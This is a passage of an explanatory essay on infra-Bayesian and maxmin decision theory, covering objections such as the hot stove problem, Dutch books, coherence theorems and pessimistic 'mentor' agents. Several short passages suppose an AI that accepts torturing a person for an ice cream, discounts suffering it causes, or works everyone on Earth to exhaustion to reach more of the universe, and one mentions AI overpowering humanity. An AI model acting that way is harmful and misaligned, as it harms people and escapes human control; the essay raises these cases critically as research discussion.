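This reply assumes that Murphy must decide who won without knowing how the coin will land, and that the agent will stick to its plan after the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent faces a plain bet on Anabel, which it would refuse if it evaluated it afresh.

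Appel and Kosoy, who signed the introduction to their sequence as Diffractor and Vanessa, do not accept the first assumption in general. They use deterministic policies, partly because a randomised policy assumes random bits that the rest of the environment can never read. Their agent can still use a coin or a random number generator, but that device is part of the environment and might be biased, insecure or missing. The hedge then helps only under laws that make the coin fair and independent of the match.

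The refusal also requires an extraordinarily wide credal set. If the set stops short of 0 and 1 by even one in a billion, the agent will back either player without a coin. An infra-Bayesian agent would do this if it gave a probability of just two in a billion to a law under which each player was equally likely to have won. The problem arises when the agent reasons that its set should run from 0 to 1 because a perfect reasoner would be certain. The maxmin rule neither requires nor forbids this reasoning, which would apply to every past event.

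### Strokes, meteors and unpredictable bits

Readers of the infra-Bayesianism introduction raised similar worries in the comments. One wrote that they don't choose policies by how well they do in the worst case, in which they have a stroke in the next few seconds and die. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't either, because one of its laws can cap the chance of such a stroke, and the agent would learn this law and plan accordingly. She wrote that the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

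Another reader imagined an agent playing slot machines in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. The reply under Diffractor and Vanessa's post supposes that the agent gives 95 per cent probability to the machines behaving normally and 5 per cent to a law under which anything can happen. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = 0.95\,V_{\text{normal}}(\pi) + 0.05\,V_{\text{anything}}(\pi)$$

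Under the second law, Murphy sends the meteor and every policy scores the same. The second term is a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice. A law under which a meteor of bliss makes everything wonderful, whatever the agent does, wouldn't affect the choice either.

The reader answered that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something. The reply conceded that an agent with nothing but Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. At 5 per cent, a goodbye is worthwhile only if the value it loses in the normal world is less than 1/19 of the value it gains in the other. The agent might phone its parents, but it would then go back to the machines.

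A third exchange was about a string of bits. The even-numbered bits come from a fair coin, and another agent picks the odd-numbered ones, perhaps with a slight preference for 1. A risk-averse person might make a small bet that an odd-numbered bit will be 1. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them. Appel answered that the agent also has more informative laws, under which such bets are worthwhile. It would probably bet on those bits now and then and stop if it kept losing.

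Kosoy added that with an ordinary credal set and utility linear in money, the best stake on a single bet is always all or nothing. The richer objects in the full theory allow stakes in between. The reader then asked what fact about the world would make one of these objects the right one, because choosing one seemed like a way to rationalise the behaviour. Kosoy said that an ordinary credal set guarantees a minimum utility if the truth lies inside it, while the richer objects give a minimum that depends on what the truth is. That explains what the objects mean, but the designer must still choose one.

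The prior over laws addresses Soares's complaint that a maxmin agent must stay defensive forever. It can even change the agent's choice in the Game of Drawers. An infra-Bayesian agent will pick drawer B if it gives a probability above one third to a law that makes the boxes equally likely and the rest to a law that doesn't constrain their probabilities. If it plays repeatedly and sees which boxes come up, it can learn more.

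His charge of arbitrariness still applies in a weaker form, because what counts as "unknowable" is whatever none of the agent's laws pins down, and that depends on which laws the designer supplied. Kosoy's defence is that a precise prior would need something worse, the false assumption that the whole universe is easy to compute. This is a good reason to leave some things open, but it doesn't show that the agent should evaluate them by their worst case.

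### The hot stove

David Matolcsi, who spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism on a fellowship with Kosoy as his mentor, published several objections in 2023. One of them, the hot stove problem, concerns the guarantees. In it, an agent has burned its hand many times and learned a law under which the stove always burns and everything else is left open. One would hope that the agent never touches the stove again.

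Now the rain stops. Under this law, Murphy could have kept it raining, so the agent may suspect that the sunshine is a trap and leave the stove alone. Then the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and the sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. Murphy would never give the agent that much to cause one burn. A policy that touches the stove after such good luck therefore loses nothing against Murphy's best play, and low regret doesn't rule it out. The guarantee fails for the same reason as in the square-free example, where a large enough loss per bit made it pointless for Murphy to set the trap.

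Matolcsi grants that the story is somewhat unfair. If the agent also has a law that explains most of the good luck, only a small unexplained remainder is left, and Murphy might well give that up to cause a burn. The guarantee then holds again. An obvious repair is to add laws under which events unrelated to the stove cause the agent an average loss of at most $c$, but it is hard to choose the period to average over. A law about every hundred turns fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole life has to include its discount rate, which can make the class of laws impossible to learn. For instance, if one hypothesis is that the stove will burn the agent for half its life and then turn things to gold, the agent can test it only by spending half its life touching stoves.

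Kosoy accepts that the regret bounds don't rule out touching the stove, but she expects natural algorithms to avoid it anyway. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if that were part of the best policy under some plausible hypothesis. She looked for a stronger guarantee that would exclude this behaviour but ran into difficulties. She tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never finish learning that the stove is bad, since touching it might always have some hidden benefit. Matolcsi still finds it strange that the weather should affect a lesson the agent has already learned.

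The objection is best read as identifying a gap in what the theorems prove. It gives no reason to expect that a sensibly designed agent would burn itself, and the classical guarantees have a similar gap. But the case for infra-Bayesianism rests on its guarantees, and this one fails for the kind of simple regularity that laws are supposed to capture.

### Acting as if nothing were bad

Matolcsi's other main objection concerns ethics. In 2021 Kosoy extended the theory to infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent describes the universe from the outside and values it by which computations the universe runs. Its original version obeyed a monotonicity principle, under which the agent could act only as if no event had negative value. Matolcsi argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism leads to the same result with two added assumptions.

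The first is that the badness of repeating exactly the same suffering grows more slowly than the number of repetitions. Many people find this plausible for perfect simulations, because it seems odd that a computer would do twice the harm by running every step twice to check for errors. The second is that the agent's laws place no useful limit on what happens in the parts of the universe it can't observe.

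Suppose someone offers to give a child an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years. In the worst case, the unobserved universe already contains an enormous number of copies of that very torture and no copies of that child enjoying that ice cream. If badness grows as the square root of the number of copies, and there are already a trillion, one more adds only

$$\sqrt{10^{12}+1}-\sqrt{10^{12}}\;\approx\; 5\times10^{-7}$$

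of the badness of a single isolated case. With more copies it adds even less. The ice cream counts in full, so the agent accepts. A precise Bayesian with the same values has no reason to think that the hidden universe contains more of the torture than of the ice cream, and can refuse.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion depends on the second assumption, that anything might be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism included this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its concepts, and she did not know whether those properties were necessary. She has also suggested that such an agent might cause little suffering in practice, because resources used to cause suffering cannot be used to create happiness. Matolcsi thinks this argument is far too weak to rely on, because the agent could still work everyone on Earth to exhaustion if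 that helped it reach more of the universe sooner.

Kosoy herself called the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the physicalist theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. She later proposed a weaker condition on hypotheses that does not imply monotonicity. Roughly, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the first must run too, and if one of two logically equivalent programs runs, the other must as well. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions without the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version.

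So the principle is no longer built into the physicalist theory. Matolcsi's argument from ordinary infra-Bayesianism still holds for an agent that combines this view of copies with laws that permit unlimited hidden suffering. Such an agent would have a reason to discount the suffering it causes, and whoever designs the laws would have to rule that out.

### Environments that are already worse than random

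Another critic defended Murphy as a fair approximation of everyday life, but only up to a point. Random changes to a body or a city nearly always make it worse, because both are highly ordered in ways that people value. An agent that doesn't understand what is disturbing its plans can therefore reasonably expect the disturbance to do harm.

Some situations, however, are worse than random. A student who guesses on a test with five options per question will score 20 per cent on average, but one who picks wrong answers on purpose can score 0. Meteorites falling on a minefield would make it safer by setting off some of the mines. If a hostile optimiser had arranged a world to maximise suffering, random disruption would probably help. The critic worried that an infra-Bayesian agent would misjudge such situations, because it expects anything unpredictable to turn out badly. The proposed remedy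 was to set the utility of a fully randomised environment to zero and have Murphy push outcomes towards zero instead of towards the minimum.

The test example is less of a problem for maxmin than it looks. Suppose a saboteur has filled in an answer sheet so that it scores at most 10 per cent. Replacing the answers with random guesses gives an expected score of 20 per cent whatever the correct answers are, so maxmin recommends guessing. As with the tennis match, this works only if Murphy can't predict the guesses. The minefield is harder for maxmin because, if the agent's laws don't cover what meteorites do to mines, Murphy can make the bombardment as harmful as it likes, and the agent will see no benefit in it.

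The proposed remedy would also remove the guarantee that the minimum provides. If Murphy only pushed towards randomness, the agent could do worse than its calculated value when facing a real adversary.

### Is the theory worth the trouble?

Matolcsi concluded overall that infra-Bayesianism had produced many definitions and conjectures but very few results showing that its agents have a desirable property that earlier idealised agents lacked. He also doubted that such results would matter in time. He guessed that the first AI systems able to overpower humanity would resemble a combination of Napoleon and the bomb designer Edward Teller more than any mathematical ideal, and he argued that knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimisation would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon.

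In the discussion of the review, Kosoy pointed to repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, where an ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best achievable reward. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it in these games, as long as the rewards don't depend on what the agent would do after observations that never occur. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 and the first working agent in 2026 have also weakened the complaint about missing results. None of this is relevant to the Napoleon argument, which is about whether real systems will come close enough to any ideal for the theory to describe them.

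A reader also asked Matolcsi whether such a paranoid agent would do worse than a Bayesian when its environment isn't adversarial. He agreed that infra-Bayesianism is unnecessarily paranoid. In its favour, he said its laws need less detail than a Bayesian's hypotheses, though he suspected they would still need too much.

### Conservatism as a safety property

Some of this paranoia might be welcome in a very powerful AI, where a missed opportunity is usually less bad than a catastrophe. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave an early formal statement of this view in 2020. Their agent ranks its models of the world by their probability given the evidence, and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to pass a threshold. It then maximises its worst-case expected reward over those models. With a higher threshold, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.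 It can also hand control to a human mentor when it expects the mentor to do better than its own pessimistic estimate.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never itself cause an unprecedented kind of event. Its performance also comes to match or exceed its mentor's, while it asks for help less and less. The designers don't have to list the events that worry them, because the agent avoids a given novelty if it takes seriously some models in which that novelty is disastrous.

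Cohen noticed that this way of choosing actions resembles infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy replied that the two theories address different problems. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability and use pessimism to avoid irreversible mistakes, whereas infra-Bayesianism is a response to non-realizability. She thought there might be a way to merge them.

A pessimistic agent of this sort can't distinguish a dangerous novelty from a useful one. If it avoids every unprecedented event, it won't release an engineered virus, but it also won't try a new vaccine unless its mentor does so first. The infra-Bayesian agent in the 2026 trap experiment similarly gave up reward in worlds that were in fact safe.

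An agent can also be conservative without a maxmin rule. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a precise Bayesian, but the possibility of a large negative reward makes it cautious about novel schemes. This is close to what Soares recommended, because the caution comes from how bad the agent thinks an outcome could be. The designers must therefore choose the size of that negative reward and a prior that gives it enough probability to matter, much as the designers of a maxmin agent must choose the width of the credal set.

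## Exploitability, Dutch books and coherence theorems

An agent that turns down good bets is missing out, but that doesn't mean anyone can take its money. The usual test of exploitability is a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. A maxmin agent with a fixed credal set passes this test. If $\underline{E}[X]$ is the lowest expected value of a bet $X$ over the set, then for any two bets

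$$\underline{E}[X+Y]\;\ge\;\underline{E}[X]+\underline{E}[Y]$$

The right side uses the worst distribution for each bet separately, while the left side uses a single distribution for both. If the agent accepts $X$ and $Y$ separately, neither has a negative worst-case expected value, so the pair doesn't either and can't be a guaranteed loss.

The two sides can differ, though, and then the agent may refuse two bets separately that it would accept together. Take the earlier coin, whose chance of heads $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and add a second ticket that costs 0.50 and pays 1.10 on tails. Its worst-case expected value, at $p = 0.6$, is $-0.06$, the same as the worst case for the earlier ticket on heads. Together the two tickets cost 1.00 and pay 1.10 however the coin lands, so the agent accepts the pair for a sure gain of 0.10.

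### Bets that arrive one at a time

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used bets like these to argue that no perfectly rational agent has imprecise probabilities. He offers an agent two bets in quick succession on some proposition, such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't;
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

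The agent knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and doesn't change its mind about the weather in between. Taking both yields 5 dollars for sure. A precise Bayesian accepts A if its probability of rain is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Suppose instead that the agent's probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The lowest expected value is -5 dollars for A and -7.50 dollars for B, so a maxmin agent that judges each bet by itself refuses both.

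An agent that refuses both bets ends up with nothing when it could have had 5 dollars. This is better than being the victim of a Dutch book, who ends up with less than they started with. Elga still thinks refusing both bets is irrational, because accepting both is better whatever the weather, but he admits he has no further argument for this premise. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who had long defended imprecise probabilities, accepted that a rational agent might refuse both.

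Elga counts Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule among those that allow an agent to refuse both bets. But a maxmin agent refuses both only if it ignores one bet while considering the other. Suppose it looks ahead and counts its total winnings. If it has taken A, adding B turns a position worth $-5$ in the worst case into a sure 5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and win nothing. It can foresee this when it decides about A, so it takes A and then B.

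The more permissive rule described earlier, which forbids an option only if some other option does better under every distribution, is more vulnerable. It permits the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, so the agent can end up refusing both. Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its probability range, but it would then price a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which leaves little reason to decline to name a probability. Or its range could narrow to fit whatever it has just done, but then putting on a rain poncho would make it more confident of rain.

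The most serious reply is that an agent that refuses A should at the same time plan to accept B, and then keep to the plan. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered B either after refusing A or without ever having seen A. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs from then on are the same in both cases, so he sees no reason why B should be compulsory in the first and optional in the second. Defenders of resolute choice hold that rational agents sometimes carry out a plan even when it no longer serves their current desires. They answer that people who keep their plans do better by their own standards.

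Agents with precise probabilities can have the same trouble if they are risk-averse. *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), an Oxford lecture handout, considers two gambles that each win 2 on one outcome and lose 1 on the other. They win on opposite outcomes, so taking both gains 1 for sure. Some versions of risk-weighted utility theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, require an agent to decline each gamble. For instance, an agent that thinks the outcomes equally likely, but weights the better one by the square of its probability, values each gamble at $-1 + 0.25\times 3 = -0.25$.

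### Paying not to look

A reader of Soares's work on Knightian uncertainty found a case that does more damage to maxmin. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets the heads ticket or the tails ticket on the mysterious coin, and the agent has to accept or refuse before seeing the fair coin. Accepting is worth

$$\tfrac12(1.10p-0.50)+\tfrac12\big(1.10(1-p)-0.50\big)=+0.05$$

for every $p$, so the agent accepts. If it sees the fair coin first, it faces one particular ticket, worth $-0.06$ in the worst case, and refuses. Looking therefore leaves it with 0 instead of 0.05, and it would pay up to 0.05 not to look.

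This inconsistency can also produce a guaranteed loss. Suppose the agent accepts the ticket in advance, sees how the fair coin landed, and is then offered the chance to cancel the ticket for 0.05. Keeping the ticket now has a worst case of $-0.06$, so the agent pays to cancel and loses 0.05 however either coin lands. The earlier inequality doesn't prevent this because the agent changed its valuation of the ticket after an observation. If the agent foresaw the cancellation offer, it would refuse the ticket at the start, which avoids the loss but also gives up the gain.

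Another reader replied that the fault lay in how the agent updates, not in maxmin itself. Infra-Bayesianism takes the same view. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who built the working agent described earlier, write the update as

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

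Here $\mu$ is a distribution over histories, $\lambda$ scales it, and $b$ is a fixed amount that the agent adds to the expected value. $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is what the agent's plan earns in each history. When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent still counts the expected value from those histories by adding it to $b$.

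Suppose the fair coin lands heads and the agent holds the heads ticket. It had planned to accept the tails ticket too, so the branch that didn't happen contributes $\tfrac12(1.10(1-p)-0.50) = 0.30-0.55p$. Accepting now contributes $0.55p-0.25$, which brings the total to $+0.05$ for every $p$. Refusing contributes 0, which leaves $0.30-0.55p$, or $-0.03$ in the worst case, at $p=0.6$. The agent therefore accepts, as it had planned, and has no reason to avoid looking. A final rescaling of the whole set doesn't affect the ranking. An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still prefers the plan it preferred before. With a single distribution, the branch that didn't happen adds the same amount to every option, so the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

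The update only ensures that the agent follows its plan. If the agent had planned to refuse the tails ticket, nothing would carry over, accepting the heads ticket would have a worst case of $-0.03$, and refusing it would also be consistent. The agent avoids that plan because it compares whole plans at the start. Elga's objection about Sally also applies here, since two agents with identical beliefs and prospects may still choose differently because of a branch that never happened. The benefit is that the agent never pays to avoid information.

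### Is the repaired agent just a Bayesian?

The reader who raised the coin problem suspected that an agent that picks its whole strategy in advance would be equivalent to some Bayesian. The complete class theorem supports this suspicion. *Complete Class* formulates the theorem in terms of possible states of the world, observations and actions. It applies to finite problems where agents may randomise. If a strategy in such a problem is not optimal under any prior, another strategy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

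But the repaired agent can act like a Bayesian with a different prior in each problem. If it will only ever be offered the heads ticket, it refuses, as a Bayesian would if $p$ were below 5/11 (about 0.455). It also refuses if it will only ever be offered the tails ticket, which a Bayesian would do only if $p$ were above 6/11 (about 0.545), so no single prior explains both choices. A defender of maxmin in the same discussion imagined an agent that can work out whether its world contains only the heads ticket, only the tails ticket, or two copies of itself with one ticket each. That agent would buy only in the last case.

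A precise Bayesian brings the same prior to every problem, while a maxmin agent behaves as though it chose its prior after seeing the problem. This difference shrinks as the maxmin agent treats more of its lifetime decisions as a single problem, because offers on opposite sides then tend to cancel, as the two tickets do.

### A predictor that exploits Bayesians

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism have an example in which the Bayesian loses money. A predictor knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can foresee how the agent would answer each. It asks one of them. The agent can decline, or it can answer and win 1.10 if it is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. The agent thinks yes and no equally likely for both questions and treats the predictor's choice as unrelated to its own answers, so it values answering at $+0.05$. But whenever the agent would get at least one question wrong, the predictor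 asks such a question. The agent would get both right only a quarter of the time, so its average result per round is

$$\tfrac14\times1.10-\tfrac34\times1=-0.475$$

The agent still wins a quarter of the rounds, so this isn't strictly a Dutch book, but its losses accumulate. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a law that makes the answers equally likely and leaves the choice of question open. Whatever answers it plans, Murphy can choose the questions just as the predictor does, so the agent declines and gets 0.

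A natural reply is that a Bayesian should treat the question it receives as evidence, but that helps only if the agent also accounts for how the predictor responds to the agent. Suppose the agent plans to answer yes to everything, and the predictor picks the first question unless that is the only one the agent would get right. If the first question comes up, the chance that its answer is yes is only 1/3. The agent might then want to switch to no, but the predictor would have foreseen the switch and chosen accordingly.

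A Bayesian that models the question as depending on its own plan can work out that it will be right only a quarter of the time, and it will decline to play. This dependence doesn't require backward causation, because the prediction comes before the question. Even a Bayesian that gives such a predictor a small prior probability should soon notice that it is losing three rounds in four.

The example therefore shows what happens to a Bayesian with one particular false assumption, not to Bayesians in general. It fits the broader worry about non-realizability, but an infra-Bayesian agent could make the same mistake if it considered only laws under which the predictor chose at random. If the questioner is harmless, an agent that declines gives up 0.05 a round until it learns this. A maxmin agent could also earn the 0.05 by answering with a coin flip that the predictor can't foresee, since it would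 be right half the time.

### What the coherence theorems assume

The best-known coherence theorem is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. It concerns an agent that chooses among lotteries with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, it prefers $X$ to $Z$.
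- Continuity: if $Y$ lies between $X$ and $Z$ in its ranking, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Savage's theorem, described earlier, does not assume known probabilities, but its sure-thing principle is a similar requirement.

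Maxmin keeps completeness, since it assigns every option a number, but it violates independence. The agent would rather refuse the heads ticket than take it, and the same is true of the tails ticket. By independence, it should also prefer refusing to taking an even mixture of the two tickets, but it values the mixture at $+0.05$.

Yudkowsky has used coherence theorems to argue that an agent that departs from expected utility maximisation must be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative in some cases and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that the theorems show only that an agent that satisfies their axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Concluding that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms requires money-pump arguments, which describe a series of trades that would exploit any agent that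 violated the axioms. These arguments are not theorems, and they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

The money pump for completeness assumes that an agent ignores the options it has turned down. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to a slightly worse $A^-$ but cannot rank $B$ against either. It might swap $A$ for $B$, and then $B$ for $A^-$, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by refusing any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The paid cancellation, a money pump for independence, similarly assumes that the agent disregards branches that didn't happen. The infra-Bayesian update rejects this assumption.

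A critical commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title wrong because the theorems are real and bear on agents with a certain kind of coherence. The commenter also wanted a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion. The objection to the title is fair, but Yudkowsky's conclusion still needs the extra assumptions. Savage's version has a further problem. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that, over the full range of acts Savage allows, no single state has any weight by itself. Improving an act in one state then leaves its expected utility unchanged, so a dominated act can still count as optimal.

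Thornley's discussion of completeness helps maxmin only indirectly, because maxmin agents have complete preferences. Kosoy has looked for an analogue of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for infra-Bayesian agents. In her version, the options are credal sets, and the aim is to determine which of them could be the unique best choice under some utility function. The commenter harfe found a counterexample to her conjecture as stated, in which the available sets are all the ranges from 0 to $x$, with $x$ at most 1. The range from 0 to 1 meets the conjecture's condition, but it can never be the unique best choice, because every smaller range has a worst case at least as good. harfe suggested also requiring that the chosen set contain no other available set.

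### Imprecise beliefs without the worst case

DiGiovanni defends imprecise beliefs on different grounds. He thinks evidence sometimes fails to settle whether one outcome is more likely than another, and that people should then decline to rank them. His example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. It might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hold back only the careful developers. Suppose someone who can't say which effect is more likely learns that an open letter for a pause has 40,000 signatures rather than 34,000. If they had thought the two effects exactly equally likely, this small piece of evidence should tip them, but DiGiovanni thinks it may leave them as undecided as before.

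One could average the distributions in the set to get a single best guess, but DiGiovanni sees no principled way to choose the weights. Bas van Fraassen's cube factory illustrates the difficulty. The factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. The chance that a cube's side is below one half is 1/2 if every side length is equally likely, but 1/4 if every face area is equally likely.

One critic replied that a single distribution over a coin's possible biases can represent uncertainty about its bias, and that it would take a very strong argument to show that no distribution could represent someone's knowledge. DiGiovanni answered by asking what prior the critic would assign to a superintelligence in a thousand years sharing roughly human values, and why exactly that number was right. They therefore disagree about who has the burden of proof. A precise Bayesian can always supply a number,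 but that doesn't show that the evidence favours it over nearby numbers.

DiGiovanni starts from maximality, the permissive decision rule mentioned earlier. It leaves each ticket on the mysterious coin optional but rules out a plan to refuse both, because taking both is better by 0.10 under every distribution. He replies to the exploitation worry that an agent with indeterminate beliefs can still avoid dominated strategies without acting against its preferences. To do so, the agent has to choose whole plans, or at least remember what it has turned down, which is again what Elga objects to in Sally's case.

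When maximality permits several options, DiGiovanni would choose between them for other reasons, such as duties that don't depend on long-run consequences. A critic replying to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* objected that if the set of probabilities is wide enough to make a real difference, maximality permits basically everything, and made a similar complaint about infra-Bayesian maxmin.

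In an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, a donor who cares about all future consequences may be free under maximality to give either to a charity that distributes malaria nets or to one that grants wishes to sick children. This is because nets may increase population growth, whose distant effects could be good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that the rule still leads to sensible choices about local goals, since no plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to use the pavement. He blames the ambition to weigh every consequence, not the imprecise beliefs. But this is a serious limitation for an AI with large-scale goals, because its behaviour would depend heavily on whatever it used to choose among the permitted options.

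### Would training and competition remove imprecision?

Dutch books put little pressure on an agent that plans ahead and updates in the infra-Bayesian way, but training for ordinary performance can still affect how it bets. Suppose developers train an AI on many single bets like the heads ticket, with coins that come up heads half the time on average. Accepting earns an average of 0.05 a bet and refusing earns nothing, so training for average reward would push the AI to accept, as if it had a prior of one half. If someone chose the coins to beat the AI, training would push it to refuse. In either case, the pressure applies only in the situations that training covers.

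A similar argument applies to incomplete preferences. An agent that has them behaves somewhat like a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto a change. When the environment keeps offering sure gains, members that agree to trade concessions do better than those that block each other, and the committee comes to act more like a single expected utility maximiser. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* argues for a similar end point through reflection instead of competition. Neither argument settles whether maxmin agents would end up there too, since the repaired maxmin agent already takes the sure gain and does not want to change how it updates. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* asks whether minds might instead develop into other stable forms.

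In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy sketches a different kind of selection argument. She supposes that a finite program acts optimally in the long run in an environment too complex for any finite program to describe. The program can't be optimal in that environment alone, because then one could use it to describe the environment in finitely many bits. It must therefore do well in infinitely many environments, which makes it a learning algorithm. She assumes that the environment contains no traps, and lists as an open question whether the algorithm must also be infra-Bayesian.

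According to Matolcsi, Vanessa Kosoy guesses that infra-Bayesianism improves on ordinary probability and decision theory in a way that matters for advanced agents. She expects the theory to give useful insights into real systems, even though they would only approximate it. Matolcsi doubts that even highly optimised agents would use worst-case reasoning, partly because of his torture example. He expects the first dangerous AIs to be more like Napoleon than any mathematical ideal, and he thinks the only part of either theory likely to help people understand such an AI is the basic observation that it updates on evidence in a roughly Bayesian way.
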